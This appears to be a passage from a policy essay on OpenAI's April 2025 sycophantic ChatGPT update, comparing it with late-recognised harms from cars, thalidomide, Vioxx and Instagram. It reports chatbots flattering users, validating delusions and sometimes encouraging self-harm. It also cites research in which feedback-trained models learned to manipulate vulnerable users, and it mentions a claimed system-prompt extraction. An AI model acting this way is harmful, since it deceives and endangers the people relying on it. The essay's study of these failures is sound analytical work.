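The last check was an A/B test, in which some live users get a new version and others keep the old one. OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. The results favoured the update, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

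The A/B test complicates the argument for a sociotechnical approach. It was the only step in which ordinary people used the product for their own purposes, as advocates of wider testing recommend, yet its result was misleading. OpenAI measured whether people liked the model and came back to it, which is weak evidence of whether it was good for them. For example, a user who came back every day because ChatGPT had replaced their friends would have improved the result.

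OpenAI then had to weigh the favourable numbers against its experts' doubts. It says it launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and calls this the wrong decision.

### How a thumbs-up can reward agreement

After a language model's initial training on large amounts of text, developers adjust its behaviour partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI combines several signals, which measure things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

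A simple version of the calculation shows how this could happen:

total reward = (1 − w) × primary score + w × thumbs score

The weight of the users' ratings, w, is between 0 and 1. Suppose a user plans to put their savings into a doubtful business. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.3 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.4 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its weights or scores.) With w at 0.2, the candid reply scores higher overall, by 0.70 to 0.50. With w at 0.5, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.65 to 0.55. The two scores are equal when w is 0.4. This shift can occur without anyone wanting a flattering model, and the primary signal may be as good as before.

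The explanation depends on people tending to rate agreement highly, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) documented sycophancy in several AI assistants and attributed it partly to the human judgements used in training. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) re-examined three collections of such judgements. They separated appropriate agreement, such as confirming a true statement, from agreement with a claim that called for correction. In the collection with the strongest effect, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In the collection with the weakest effect, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

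That counts against the idea that people simply like flattery. However, one of the collections, Chatbot Arena, consists of votes by ordinary users on an open website, so it most closely resembles ChatGPT's ratings. When those users made a mistaken claim about a moral or personal matter, the more agreeable reply won more often than it lost, by 23 percentage points. In a collection from paid annotators in five countries, built to study differences in values, the gap was slightly negative. Ratings seem to depend a good deal on who gives them and what they think they are judging.

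The closest evidence on thumbs-up buttons comes from a competitor's chatbot, Anthropic's Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had rated. Interactions that risked distorting users' beliefs, value judgements or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's words or adopted its judgements in ways that conflicted with their own values, apparently because many had already expressed regret. Users can give a thumbs-down only for harm they have noticed, and people who have come to believe something false don't know it's false. Sharma and colleagues could not tell how the same users would have rated a more sceptical reply, so the result doesn't prove that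 users approved because of the distortion.

An average rating can also hide what happens to a minority of users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate those users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with the rest. There is no evidence that this happened in ChatGPT, but an A/B test that compared averages would have been a poor way to detect it.

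Users' ratings were probably not the only cause. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI suspects that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone combined to produce the fault. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The profiles were synthetic and each test involved a single reply, but the result suggests that memory deserves more suspicion than OpenAI gave it.

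The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a well-known hacker claimed to have extracted the prompt, which included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe". If the claim is correct, part of the problem came from an instruction that testing the model without its system prompt would have missed.

### Unimagined, unmeasured or outweighed

A company can release a harmful product for at least three reasons:

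- Nobody imagined the harm.
- People knew the harm was possible, but nobody measured it before release.
- Someone noticed a warning sign, but those in charge gave more weight to other evidence.

The remedy depends on why the harm wasn't addressed before launch. A wider range of testers might help with harm that nobody imagined. A known harm that nobody measures needs a test. If a company noticed a warning and overrode it, more testing may change nothing, and what matters is who can stop a launch.

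OpenAI says it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the launch. Its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. A critic quoted by Fortune noted the day before the rollback that the document had an entire section on the subject.

The related danger of emotional reliance, an attachment to a chatbot that displaces a person's relationships, obligations or well-being, was also familiar. In 2020, OpenAI's staff argued over Replika, an app built on the company's technology that let people create chatbot companions, after users became dependent on it. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) listed over-reliance on human-like chatbots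 as an anticipated risk but said that its likelihood needed further analysis. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on the original model, early testers used language that suggested a bond, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases looked benign but promised to study longer-term effects.

OpenAI studied the emotional effects of ChatGPT use with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the results came out only weeks before the April update. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) reports an analysis of more than 3 million conversations, a survey of over 4,000 users and a 28-day randomised experiment with 981 people. The heaviest users showed more signs of emotional dependence. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content,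 so the researchers recommended looking at particular groups of users as well as the average. They also mentioned sycophancy as a way for a chatbot to raise its ratings by exploiting social cues.

OpenAI therefore knew about the hazard and had tools for studying its effects. The researchers had built 25 automated classifiers that searched conversations for signs such as loneliness and dependence. But OpenAI writes that it had no "specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy", and that its research on emotional reliance and on mirroring, in which a chatbot imitates the user, was not yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress in conversations.

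This part of the failure had a fairly simple remedy. Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and a test of that kind can run on a model without any users. The episode is therefore also an argument for better model tests, and a sceptic could say that OpenAI needed one more benchmark rather than a sociotechnical approach. The benchmark would have measured how often the model gave flattering answers, but someone would still have had to decide how much flattery was too much, which depends on how it affects the people who receive it.

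Even without a benchmark, OpenAI had a warning from its expert testers, but it gave more weight to favourable ratings from users. By its own account, it had asked itself whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". This worry was reasonable in general, because experts can dislike a change that most users would welcome, and delaying every update over a vague complaint would also delay real improvements. But OpenAI was wrong to treat the A/B test as independent evidence against the experts. The model had been trained partly to earn users' approval, so their approval was a weak test of whether that training had gone too far.

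It is more plausible that nobody had imagined some of what followed. In March 2025, OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the company had not seen this behaviour before. OpenAI also says that a year earlier it had not seen people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice to the same extent. The company may not have expected flattery to feed delusions on any scale, but it had been warned by the time it released HH.

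After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch based on qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add sycophancy tests and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Only the promise to act on qualitative signals addresses the decision to override the experts. But it sets no standard for how serious a warning must be, and it leaves the judgement with the company. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps it, because a launch cancelled for this reason may never become public.

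The commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that a newer and safer version was failing to connect with users. A memo attached to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

### What emerged later

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the company's first estimates of how many users showed signs of serious distress. The last column of the table applies OpenAI's percentages to 800 million weekly users, the figure that Hill and Valentino-DeVries use.

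| Possible sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The same person can appear in more than one row. OpenAI calls the estimates provisional and warns that small changes in method could alter them considerably because the conversations are so rare. Its system also flags some people by mistake, which is a common problem when measuring rare events. The estimates cover traffic from the period before October, after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default, so they don't measure how many people were in distress during the April update.

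The figures also estimate prevalence among users, which is different from harm caused by the product. People have psychotic episodes and suicidal thoughts whether or not they use a chatbot, and some of them will mention it to ChatGPT. A person who discloses a plan for suicide and receives a helpline number counts towards the 0.15% just as much as one whom the chatbot encourages. To estimate the harm caused, researchers would need to know how these people would have fared without ChatGPT. Emotional attachment to ChatGPT depends on the product by definition, but it may not be harmful. The figures do show how many people a bad reply could affect, and that group is easily large enough to justify testing for such replies.

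OpenAI also had clinicians compare replies to difficult conversations. They judged that the updated GPT-5 gave 39–52% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o, depending on the subject, though they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models, which partly fills the measurement gap it had admitted in May.

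Two studies from 2026 looked at people who reported harm. One of them, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), examined 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 users. The researchers defined 28 behaviours, used a language model to label every message for them, and checked a sample by hand. All 19 logs contained evidence of delusional thinking. About half involved scientific theories such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved the belief that the AI was sentient. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

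The researchers found markers of sycophancy in most of the chatbot's messages, though the paper gives the share as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. This broad category includes summarising what the user has just said, which a good listener might also do. More alarmingly, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of its messages. The researchers confirmed by hand 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. In response, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. For the 82 messages expressing violent thoughts, one passage in the paper gives the rate of encouragement as 17%, but the chart and introduction give it as a third. The 17% may be a slip, since it matches the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.

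These logs are the most direct evidence of how such conversations go, and they show the chatbot taking part in the delusions. They can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, because the researchers selected people who reported harm and excluded logs without signs of delusion. They also don't establish that the chatbot caused the delusions. Where the researchers could identify the model, most of the chats were with GPT-4o, which went through several versions, so the findings can't be tied specifically to the April update. Sycophancy and delusions also appeared in chats with GPT-5.

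Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues at King's College London analysed more cases in less detail in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (2026). The Human Line Project, a support group for people who say chatbots have harmed them, collected reports through an online form between August 2025 and February 2026. Removing duplicates and reports with too little information left 185, of which 95 came from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Two clinically experienced raters coded each report, and a third person settled disagreements.

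The raters found delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs. Of all 185 reports, 105 described isolation, 61 a relationship breakdown, 39 a hospital admission, 31 a job loss and four a death by suicide. ChatGPT was involved in 126 of the reports. Where people gave a date, the harm had mostly begun between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that this timing fits the April update and the arrival of memory across conversations, but also the general growth in chatbot use. The form opened in August 2025, which may have favoured recent cases.

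The 185 people chose to report harm, and nobody verified their accounts or diagnoses. The raters often disagreed about whether a short description amounted to a delusion. Most could not read the conversations, so "validated" means that the person reporting described it that way. Morrin and colleagues present the study as an early warning, not as evidence of prevalence or cause. Two of them receive research funding from OpenAI for other work, and the head of the support group is also an author. Moore and colleagues recruited some of their participants through the same group, so the two studies may overlap and are not fully independent.

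### The defence that OpenAI acted quickly

A defender of OpenAI could reply that the system worked, because the company noticed the fault within two days of completing the release, reduced it that night and began to reverse it the next day. No set of tests can anticipate everything that hundreds of millions of people will do with a product, and a fault that a company can undo quickly may not justify months of study beforehand. The maker of a drug or an aircraft, unlike a software company, can't replace its product everywhere overnight.

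The reply works well for the conspicuous flattery that HH introduced. The rollback ended most users' exposure after a few days, and most people who were told their café idea was brilliant probably came to no harm. But the reply doesn't cover anyone who acted on what the chatbot said during those days, for example by stopping a medicine or confronting a relative. OpenAI's account doesn't count such cases, and neither of the 2026 studies isolates them.

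It is even weaker for harm that began earlier or developed slowly. The version that OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, dated from late March, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had complained that the "last couple of" updates were too flattering. Restoring an older version would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's leaders had also received the strange emails before HH existed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. Some of the cases have led to lawsuits.

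OpenAI found the April fault quickly because many users disliked it and said so in public. But a person who becomes convinced over several months that a chatbot has revealed their special mission may be delighted and give it a thumbs-up. In the King's College reports that gave a duration, people had typically used a chatbot for about a year and had symptoms for about four months. Relatives reported isolation in 84% of their accounts, while users reported it in 31% of theirs. Some of that difference may reflect more severe cases, but it suggests that a company relying on complaints from its users will hear least about the most isolated people.

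## Earlier technologies whose harms were recognised late

The third premise is that companies, experts and governments have often recognised harm of this kind late. OpenAI's April 2025 update is only one case, so advocates of wider assessment also point to older consumer products. Cars, medicines and social media all reached millions of people before anyone dealt with their harms. But the reasons for the delay differed, and better testing would have helped in only some cases.

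### Cars

For decades, the American car industry treated crashes as a problem of bad driving. Kroll and colleagues describe the industry-backed view that crashes were isolated incidents for drivers, traffic police and road builders to deal with. This was partly right, since drivers do cause most crashes, but the design of the car can cause the injuries. A driver who carelessly skids off the road may die because the steering column goes through their chest, and only the manufacturer can change the steering column.

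Researchers knew that car design affected crash injuries long before the law changed. Hugh DeHaven, an engineer, studied people who had survived falls from great heights and concluded in 1942 that the body can withstand enormous forces if they are spread out. From the early 1950s, his group at Cornell University collected police and medical reports on car crashes and identified the parts that hurt people, such as rigid steering columns and doors that flew open. Manufacturers knew of the work and helped to pay for it. Ford offered seat belts and padded dashboards on its 1956 models, but Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and many in the industry concluded that safety features did not attract buyers.

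In November 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused car manufacturers of putting styling and cost ahead of safety. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise at a Senate hearing the following March. In September 1966 President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which allowed the federal government to set safety standards for new vehicles. By 1968 the government required seat belts and steering columns that absorb the force of a collision.

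According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which enforces the standards, deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from 5.5 in 1966 to about 1.1 in 2014. Advocates of regulation often cite this decline. The rate had also fallen before there were any federal standards, from about 24 in 1921 to about 5 in 1960. That earlier decline was roughly 4% a year, compared with 3% a year after the law. However, the rate had been rising in the early 1960s, so the earlier decline might not have resumed by itself.

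The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that car safety standards had not reduced deaths, because drivers who felt safer took more risks and killed more pedestrians. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration later estimated the effect of each safety technology separately, and its estimates add up to more than 600,000 lives saved between 1960 and 2012, over half of them by seat belts. The agency was judging its own work, and its total includes features that manufacturers introduced voluntarily. Still, it is hard to believe that riskier driving cancelled out a benefit of that size.

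The history of the seat belt also supports the claim that safety depends on users. New cars had belts from 1968, but in the early 1980s only about one American in seven wore them. Use rose after states began to require it, starting with New York in 1984. A laboratory test of the belt would have given the same result before and after these laws.

Nader was largely right about the industry, but his best-known example was weak. His opening chapter said the Chevrolet Corvair's rear suspension could make drivers lose control. NHTSA tested the early Corvair in 1972 and found that it handled no worse than comparable cars of its time.

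### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957. Pharmacies sold it without a prescription, and the company promoted it as exceptionally safe, partly because laboratory animals survived huge doses. Doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. If a woman took it during a certain few weeks early in pregnancy, it could stop her baby's limbs from forming and damage the ears, eyes and internal organs. The usual estimate is that about 10,000 children were born with such injuries. Many died in infancy.

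The danger therefore depended heavily on who took the drug and when. Grünenthal had not tested it on pregnant animals, and the law did not require it to. Some other companies ran such tests at the time, but a routine test in the 1950s could easily have missed the birth defects because rats and mice, the usual laboratory animals, are largely resistant to this effect of thalidomide. Researchers reproduced the defects in rabbits only after the disaster.

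By 1960, German clinics were seeing more cases of a very rare limb defect. Doctors could have found the cause sooner by systematically comparing the cases with the medicines the mothers had taken, but nobody was doing this. In November 1961 the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz, who had been asking mothers what they took, told the manufacturer Grünenthal that he suspected thalidomide. The company withdrew the drug in West Germany less than two weeks later.

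Grünenthal had an earlier warning of a different harm, because from 1959 it received reports of nerve damage in adults who took the drug for long periods. Frances Kelsey, who was reviewing the drug for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), read a published report of the nerve damage and demanded more evidence from the American manufacturer. She did not know about the birth defects when she first held up the application. The nerve damage was little guide to what the drug would do to a fetus, but it was a good reason to distrust the claim that the drug was safe. The FDA did not approve the drug in that period, but the manufacturer had given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors for loosely supervised trials, and at least 17 children in the United States were affected.

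Congress responded to the thalidomide scandal in October 1962 with the Kefauver–Harris Amendments. Until then, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within a set time. The amendments required companies to wait for approval, prove through well-controlled studies that the drug worked, and report harmful effects discovered later. The best-known requirement, proof of effectiveness, would not have stopped thalidomide, because it did help people sleep. Senator Estes Kefauver had already drafted a bill while campaigning against high prices and exaggerated claims, and the scandal gave him the votes to pass it.

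These protections also had a drawback. In a 1973 study of the amendments, Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year fell by more than half. His critics replied that the number had been falling before 1962 and that it also fell in other countries. The dispute matters for AI because a test that delays a useful product can also harm people, and those people are hard to identify.

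### Vioxx

The painkiller Vioxx shows that testing before launch can miss a harm. Merck developed it for people with arthritis whose stomachs could not tolerate older drugs, and the FDA approved it in May 1999. About 5,000 people had taken it in trials, which had not shown a clear increase in heart attacks.

That result was less reassuring than it sounds, because many of the trials were short. The number of heart problems a trial can be expected to record is:

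expected events = yearly rate per person × number of people × years of follow-up

A later trial of 2,586 people, APPROVe, found 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 people per year on Vioxx and 0.78 on a placebo. At those rates, an early trial that followed 1,000 people on each for three months would have recorded about four events on Vioxx (0.0150 × 1,000 × 0.25 = 3.75) and two on the placebo (1.95), a difference too small to tell from chance. APPROVe recorded 46 events on Vioxx and 26 on the placebo, but this took up to three years of treatment.

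Evidence of the danger had appeared much sooner. In November 2000 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published VIGOR, a trial of more than 8,000 patients that compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller. Vioxx was easier on the stomach, but 0.4% of the people taking it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen. Merck said the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not rule this out. But in March 2000 Merck's head of research, Edward Scolnick, had acknowledged in an internal email that the heart problems were real and that the company had worried about them. In 2005 the journal announced that the article had left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group and that at least two of its authors had known of them before publication. Merck said these heart attacks had occurred after the cut-off date for the analysis.

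Merck withdrew Vioxx (rofecoxib) in September 2004, when the results of the APPROVe trial came in. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni, Nartey and colleagues, 2004) pooled the earlier trials in the order they finished. By the end of 2000, the combined data already showed that patients on Vioxx had heart attacks at more than twice the rate of those in the comparison groups. A team led by Graham, an FDA scientist, estimated in the *Lancet* in 2005 that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. This is a rough estimate, made by applying the risk found in studies to the number of prescriptions. Most of those cases would have come after the results of the VIGOR trial.

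In 2007 Congress let the FDA order companies to study a drug after approval and to change its label, and required companies to post trial results in a public database. This law was better suited to the failure than the 1962 amendments had been, because it dealt with evidence that emerged after approval and with a company's ability to present that evidence favourably.

### Social media

No regulator required Meta to show that Facebook or Instagram was safe for teenagers. Meta constantly ran experiments on its users, but it designed many of them to find out what kept people on the apps. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified in August 2026 that the company focused on how often and how long people used its products, even at the expense of their mental well-being (Newsday, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). OpenAI's A/B test of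 its sycophantic update relied partly on the same kind of measure.

Meta also employed researchers who asked teenagers how the apps affected them. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published findings from internal documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former employee. According to a 2019 slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta objected that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It added that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. Both sides relied on what teenagers believed had caused their unhappiness, which justifies further research but can't establish that the app was to blame.

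Meta was better placed than anyone to do that research. According to court filings by US school districts, which Reuters reported in November 2025, it ran an experiment in 2020 in which some people stopped using Facebook for a week. They reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta ended the project without publishing the results. The company says it stopped because the method was flawed. People who give up an app for a study may well expect to feel better, which would bias their answers, but others could have judged the results for themselves if Meta had published the data.

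Outside researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Orben and Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. This correlation covers all kinds of screen use and could hide serious harm to a minority. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin looked for a causal effect by comparing students' mental health at American colleges with and without access to Facebook as it spread between 2004 and 2006. Access worsened mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, a small effect on average. The participants were college students using an early version of Facebook, so the result may not apply to a 13-year-old on Instagram. A committee of the US National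 Academies reviewed the literature in 2023 and concluded that it did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population.

Juries found social media companies liable while researchers still disagreed about how much the platforms affect the average teenager. On 24 March 2026 a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million. Lima-Strong (2026), in *Landmark verdicts could unleash new legal playbook over social media harms*, explains that the state won under its consumer protection law because Meta had misled users about the safety of its platforms. The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child (ABA Journal, 2026). A state that sues over deception mainly has to show that the company's public statements were misleading, and doesn't have to prove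 how much social media affects the average teenager.

In August 2026 Meta settled with 47 states, eight days after four of them went to trial against it. Meta denied the allegations. The main terms appear in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta must also hide like counts from them and let them choose a non-personalised feed. The settlement still needed court approval when the states announced it.

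Under its teen social media settlement, Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years, or about $1.7 billion a year, which is less than 1% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report that only about $12 billion is guaranteed, and that the rest depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar obligations. The condition makes some sense, because a teenager whom Instagram locks out at midnight can open another app. But Meta will pay less if its rivals refuse. Critics told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement doesn't restrict infinite scroll, and that the states will apparently have to keep the independent auditor's reports confidential. If so, parents and researchers will still depend on Meta for information about how its products affect children.

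### Undiscovered harm and neglected harm

In these histories, it took time to find reasonably clear evidence of harm, and then more time to act decisively on it. The table gives rough figures for both delays, though the choice of dates is debatable, especially for cars and Instagram.

| Product | Clear evidence | Who had it | Decisive action | Years on sale before the evidence | Time from evidence to action |
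|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars in the US | Crash-injury research, early 1950s | Researchers and manufacturers | Safety law, 1966 | More than 40 | About 14 years |
| Thalidomide (birth defects) | Lenz's warning, November 1961 | Lenz, then Grünenthal | Withdrawal, November 1961 | 4 | Less than 2 weeks |
| Vioxx | VIGOR, 2000 | Merck, then the FDA and journal readers | Withdrawal, 2004 | About 1 | More than 4 years |
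| Instagram | Internal surveys, 2019 | Meta | Settlement, 2026 | 9 | About 7 years |

Thalidomide is the only case in which most of the harm came before anyone had identified the cause. Better tests or better records of birth defects might have saved thousands of children. In the other cases, somebody had good reason to worry years before anything changed. Kroll and colleagues see the same pattern in industrial disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They argue that people usually knew of the danger beforehand, but social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting on it.

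For harm of this sort, another test would have given the company one more result to explain away. Disclosure would have helped more with Vioxx and Instagram, because outsiders could have examined the evidence and warned patients or parents. It would not have been enough for cars, because the Cornell findings were already public and manufacturers saw little profit in acting on them until the law required every competitor to do the same.

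However, disclosure may discourage companies from surveying their users about harms, since Meta's own surveys became some of the best evidence against the company. Requiring every company with a comparable product to do this research and publish it would avoid rewarding companies that don't look for harms. Better tests are still needed, because a company can't disclose what it never measured. OpenAI, for instance, had no figures on sycophancy to disclose when it launched its April update.

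### The problem of choosing disasters

These histories have the same limitation as the accident investigations. People remember thalidomide because it was a catastrophe, and nobody writes a history of a sedative that worked as expected. To find out how often new technologies cause hidden harm, a researcher would need to know:

share with hidden harm = new technologies whose serious harm emerged late ÷ all new technologies

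Histories of disasters give examples of warnings that proved correct, but they don't show how many warnings were made in total. This makes warnings look more reliable than they are. A historian who works backwards from a disaster will nearly always find someone who predicted it, while people who predicted disasters that never came are easier to forget.

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, first published in 2001, is the best-known collection of such histories. It examined 14 hazards, including asbestos, for which it dates the first clear warning to 1898. It argues, plausibly, that delays occur because the cost of prevention is usually immediate and falls on someone in particular, while the cost of doing nothing comes later and is spread widely. Its weakness is that it includes only cases in which people ignored a genuine warning. The editors invited industry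 representatives to suggest false alarms but received no suitable examples.

The agency tried to correct this in a second volume in 2013. One chapter, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as overreactions. It counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the supposed risk and scientists had later become highly confident that the risk did not exist. Only four cases met both conditions. In about a third of the 88 the risk was real, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled.

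Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their evidence shows that critics of regulation often chose bad examples, since four of the 88 complaints held up, but it doesn't measure how many of all warnings turn out to be false. Their strict definition of a false alarm also excludes the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, because no government restricted the vaccine, even though the scare led many British parents to refuse it.

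One of the four shows how much harm and expense a false alarm can cause. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu that resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. New strains had always caused major epidemics, so officials had good reason to worry. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country and set aside $135 million for the vaccine. About 40 million people had received it by the time the government stopped the programme in December, but the epidemic never came. The vaccine appears to have caused Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is sometimes fatal, in roughly one person per 100,000.

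A member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The head of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues rejected this during a break in the meeting, arguing that distribution would take too long. Their objection was reasonable, because the 1957 flu had arrived before most of the vaccine was used. In hindsight, though, stockpiling would have kept most of the protection and avoided nearly all of the harm.

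For medicines, researchers can calculate how often safety problems emerge after approval, because the FDA keeps a list of everything it approves. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the agency approved between 2001 and 2010. Of these, 71 (32%) later had a significant safety problem, meaning a withdrawal, a new warning of the most serious kind or a public safety alert. Half of these problems took more than four years to appear. Only three products left the market for safety reasons.

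Regulators often learn something important about a drug after it has passed some of the most demanding tests required of any consumer product. Most of the time, they respond with a warning and patients keep using the drug. This pattern is much better support than the story of Vioxx for the premise that harms are often recognised late. Nobody has a comparable record for software products, so the equivalent rate for AI is unknown.

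### How AI differs

AI chatbots differ from these products in ways that affect both delays. Developers may change a model every few weeks, whereas Vioxx stayed the same throughout the years APPROVe took to reveal its danger. A three-year study of a chatbot would mostly describe versions that nobody uses any more. Researchers can still learn about lasting features, such as training on users' approval, but they can't assume that a finding about one version applies to the next.

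Developers can also undo a change quickly, as OpenAI did in April 2025. By contrast, the average car on American roads is more than 12 years old, so a safer design takes many years to replace the existing ones. False alarms also do less harm when a change is easy to reverse. A company that withdraws an update unnecessarily can restore it the following week, whereas nobody could undo 40 million vaccinations. A developer can therefore reasonably act on weaker evidence than a drug regulator needs. This advantage doesn't extend to models that people have downloaded to their own computers, because the developer cannot recall them.

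According to a PreventionWeb summary, the 2013 *Late lessons* report warned that people now adopt new technologies faster, so risks may spread before society understands them. ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users in less than two and a half years.

Finally, an AI company usually has a record of what its chatbot told a user and can search millions of other conversations for the same pattern, whereas Lenz had to ask mothers what they remembered taking. This should make it much easier to find a harm that nobody had imagined, although logs can't show what happened to a user after the conversation ended, and privacy is a good reason not to share them freely. Logs help less with harm that a company prefers not to discuss, because they belong to the company, just as the trial data belonged to Merck and the surveys to Meta.

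## Why regulation comes late

The fourth premise is that regulation cannot be counted on to catch harm from AI in time. If regulators could reliably act before many people were hurt, developers would have less reason to study the social effects of their products themselves. Legislators acted on cars and Vioxx years after researchers had good evidence of harm. Chatbots are recent enough, and their critics have gone to court often enough, that researchers can trace fairly precisely where the delays occur.

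### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

The best-known explanation for late control comes from David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its social effects to justify doing so. However, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*), because jobs, investments and habits now depend on the technology.

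Chatbots fit this description only in part. OpenAI had named emotional reliance as a risk in August 2024, before the April 2025 update, though it didn't know how common the problem would be. The company could also reverse the update in about a day. But users' attachment, one of the effects that worried critics, later made GPT-4o harder to withdraw, even though the software was easy to change. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users said they had lost a friend, and so many complained that the company soon restored the old model for paying customers.

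Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma and neglect Collingridge's remedies. He recommended keeping alternatives available, choosing technologies that tolerate mistakes, and avoiding dependence on a few very large units. A clinic that keeps its telephone line open while it tries out a medical chatbot is following this advice. The clinic can drop the chatbot if it causes harm, even harm that nobody predicted.

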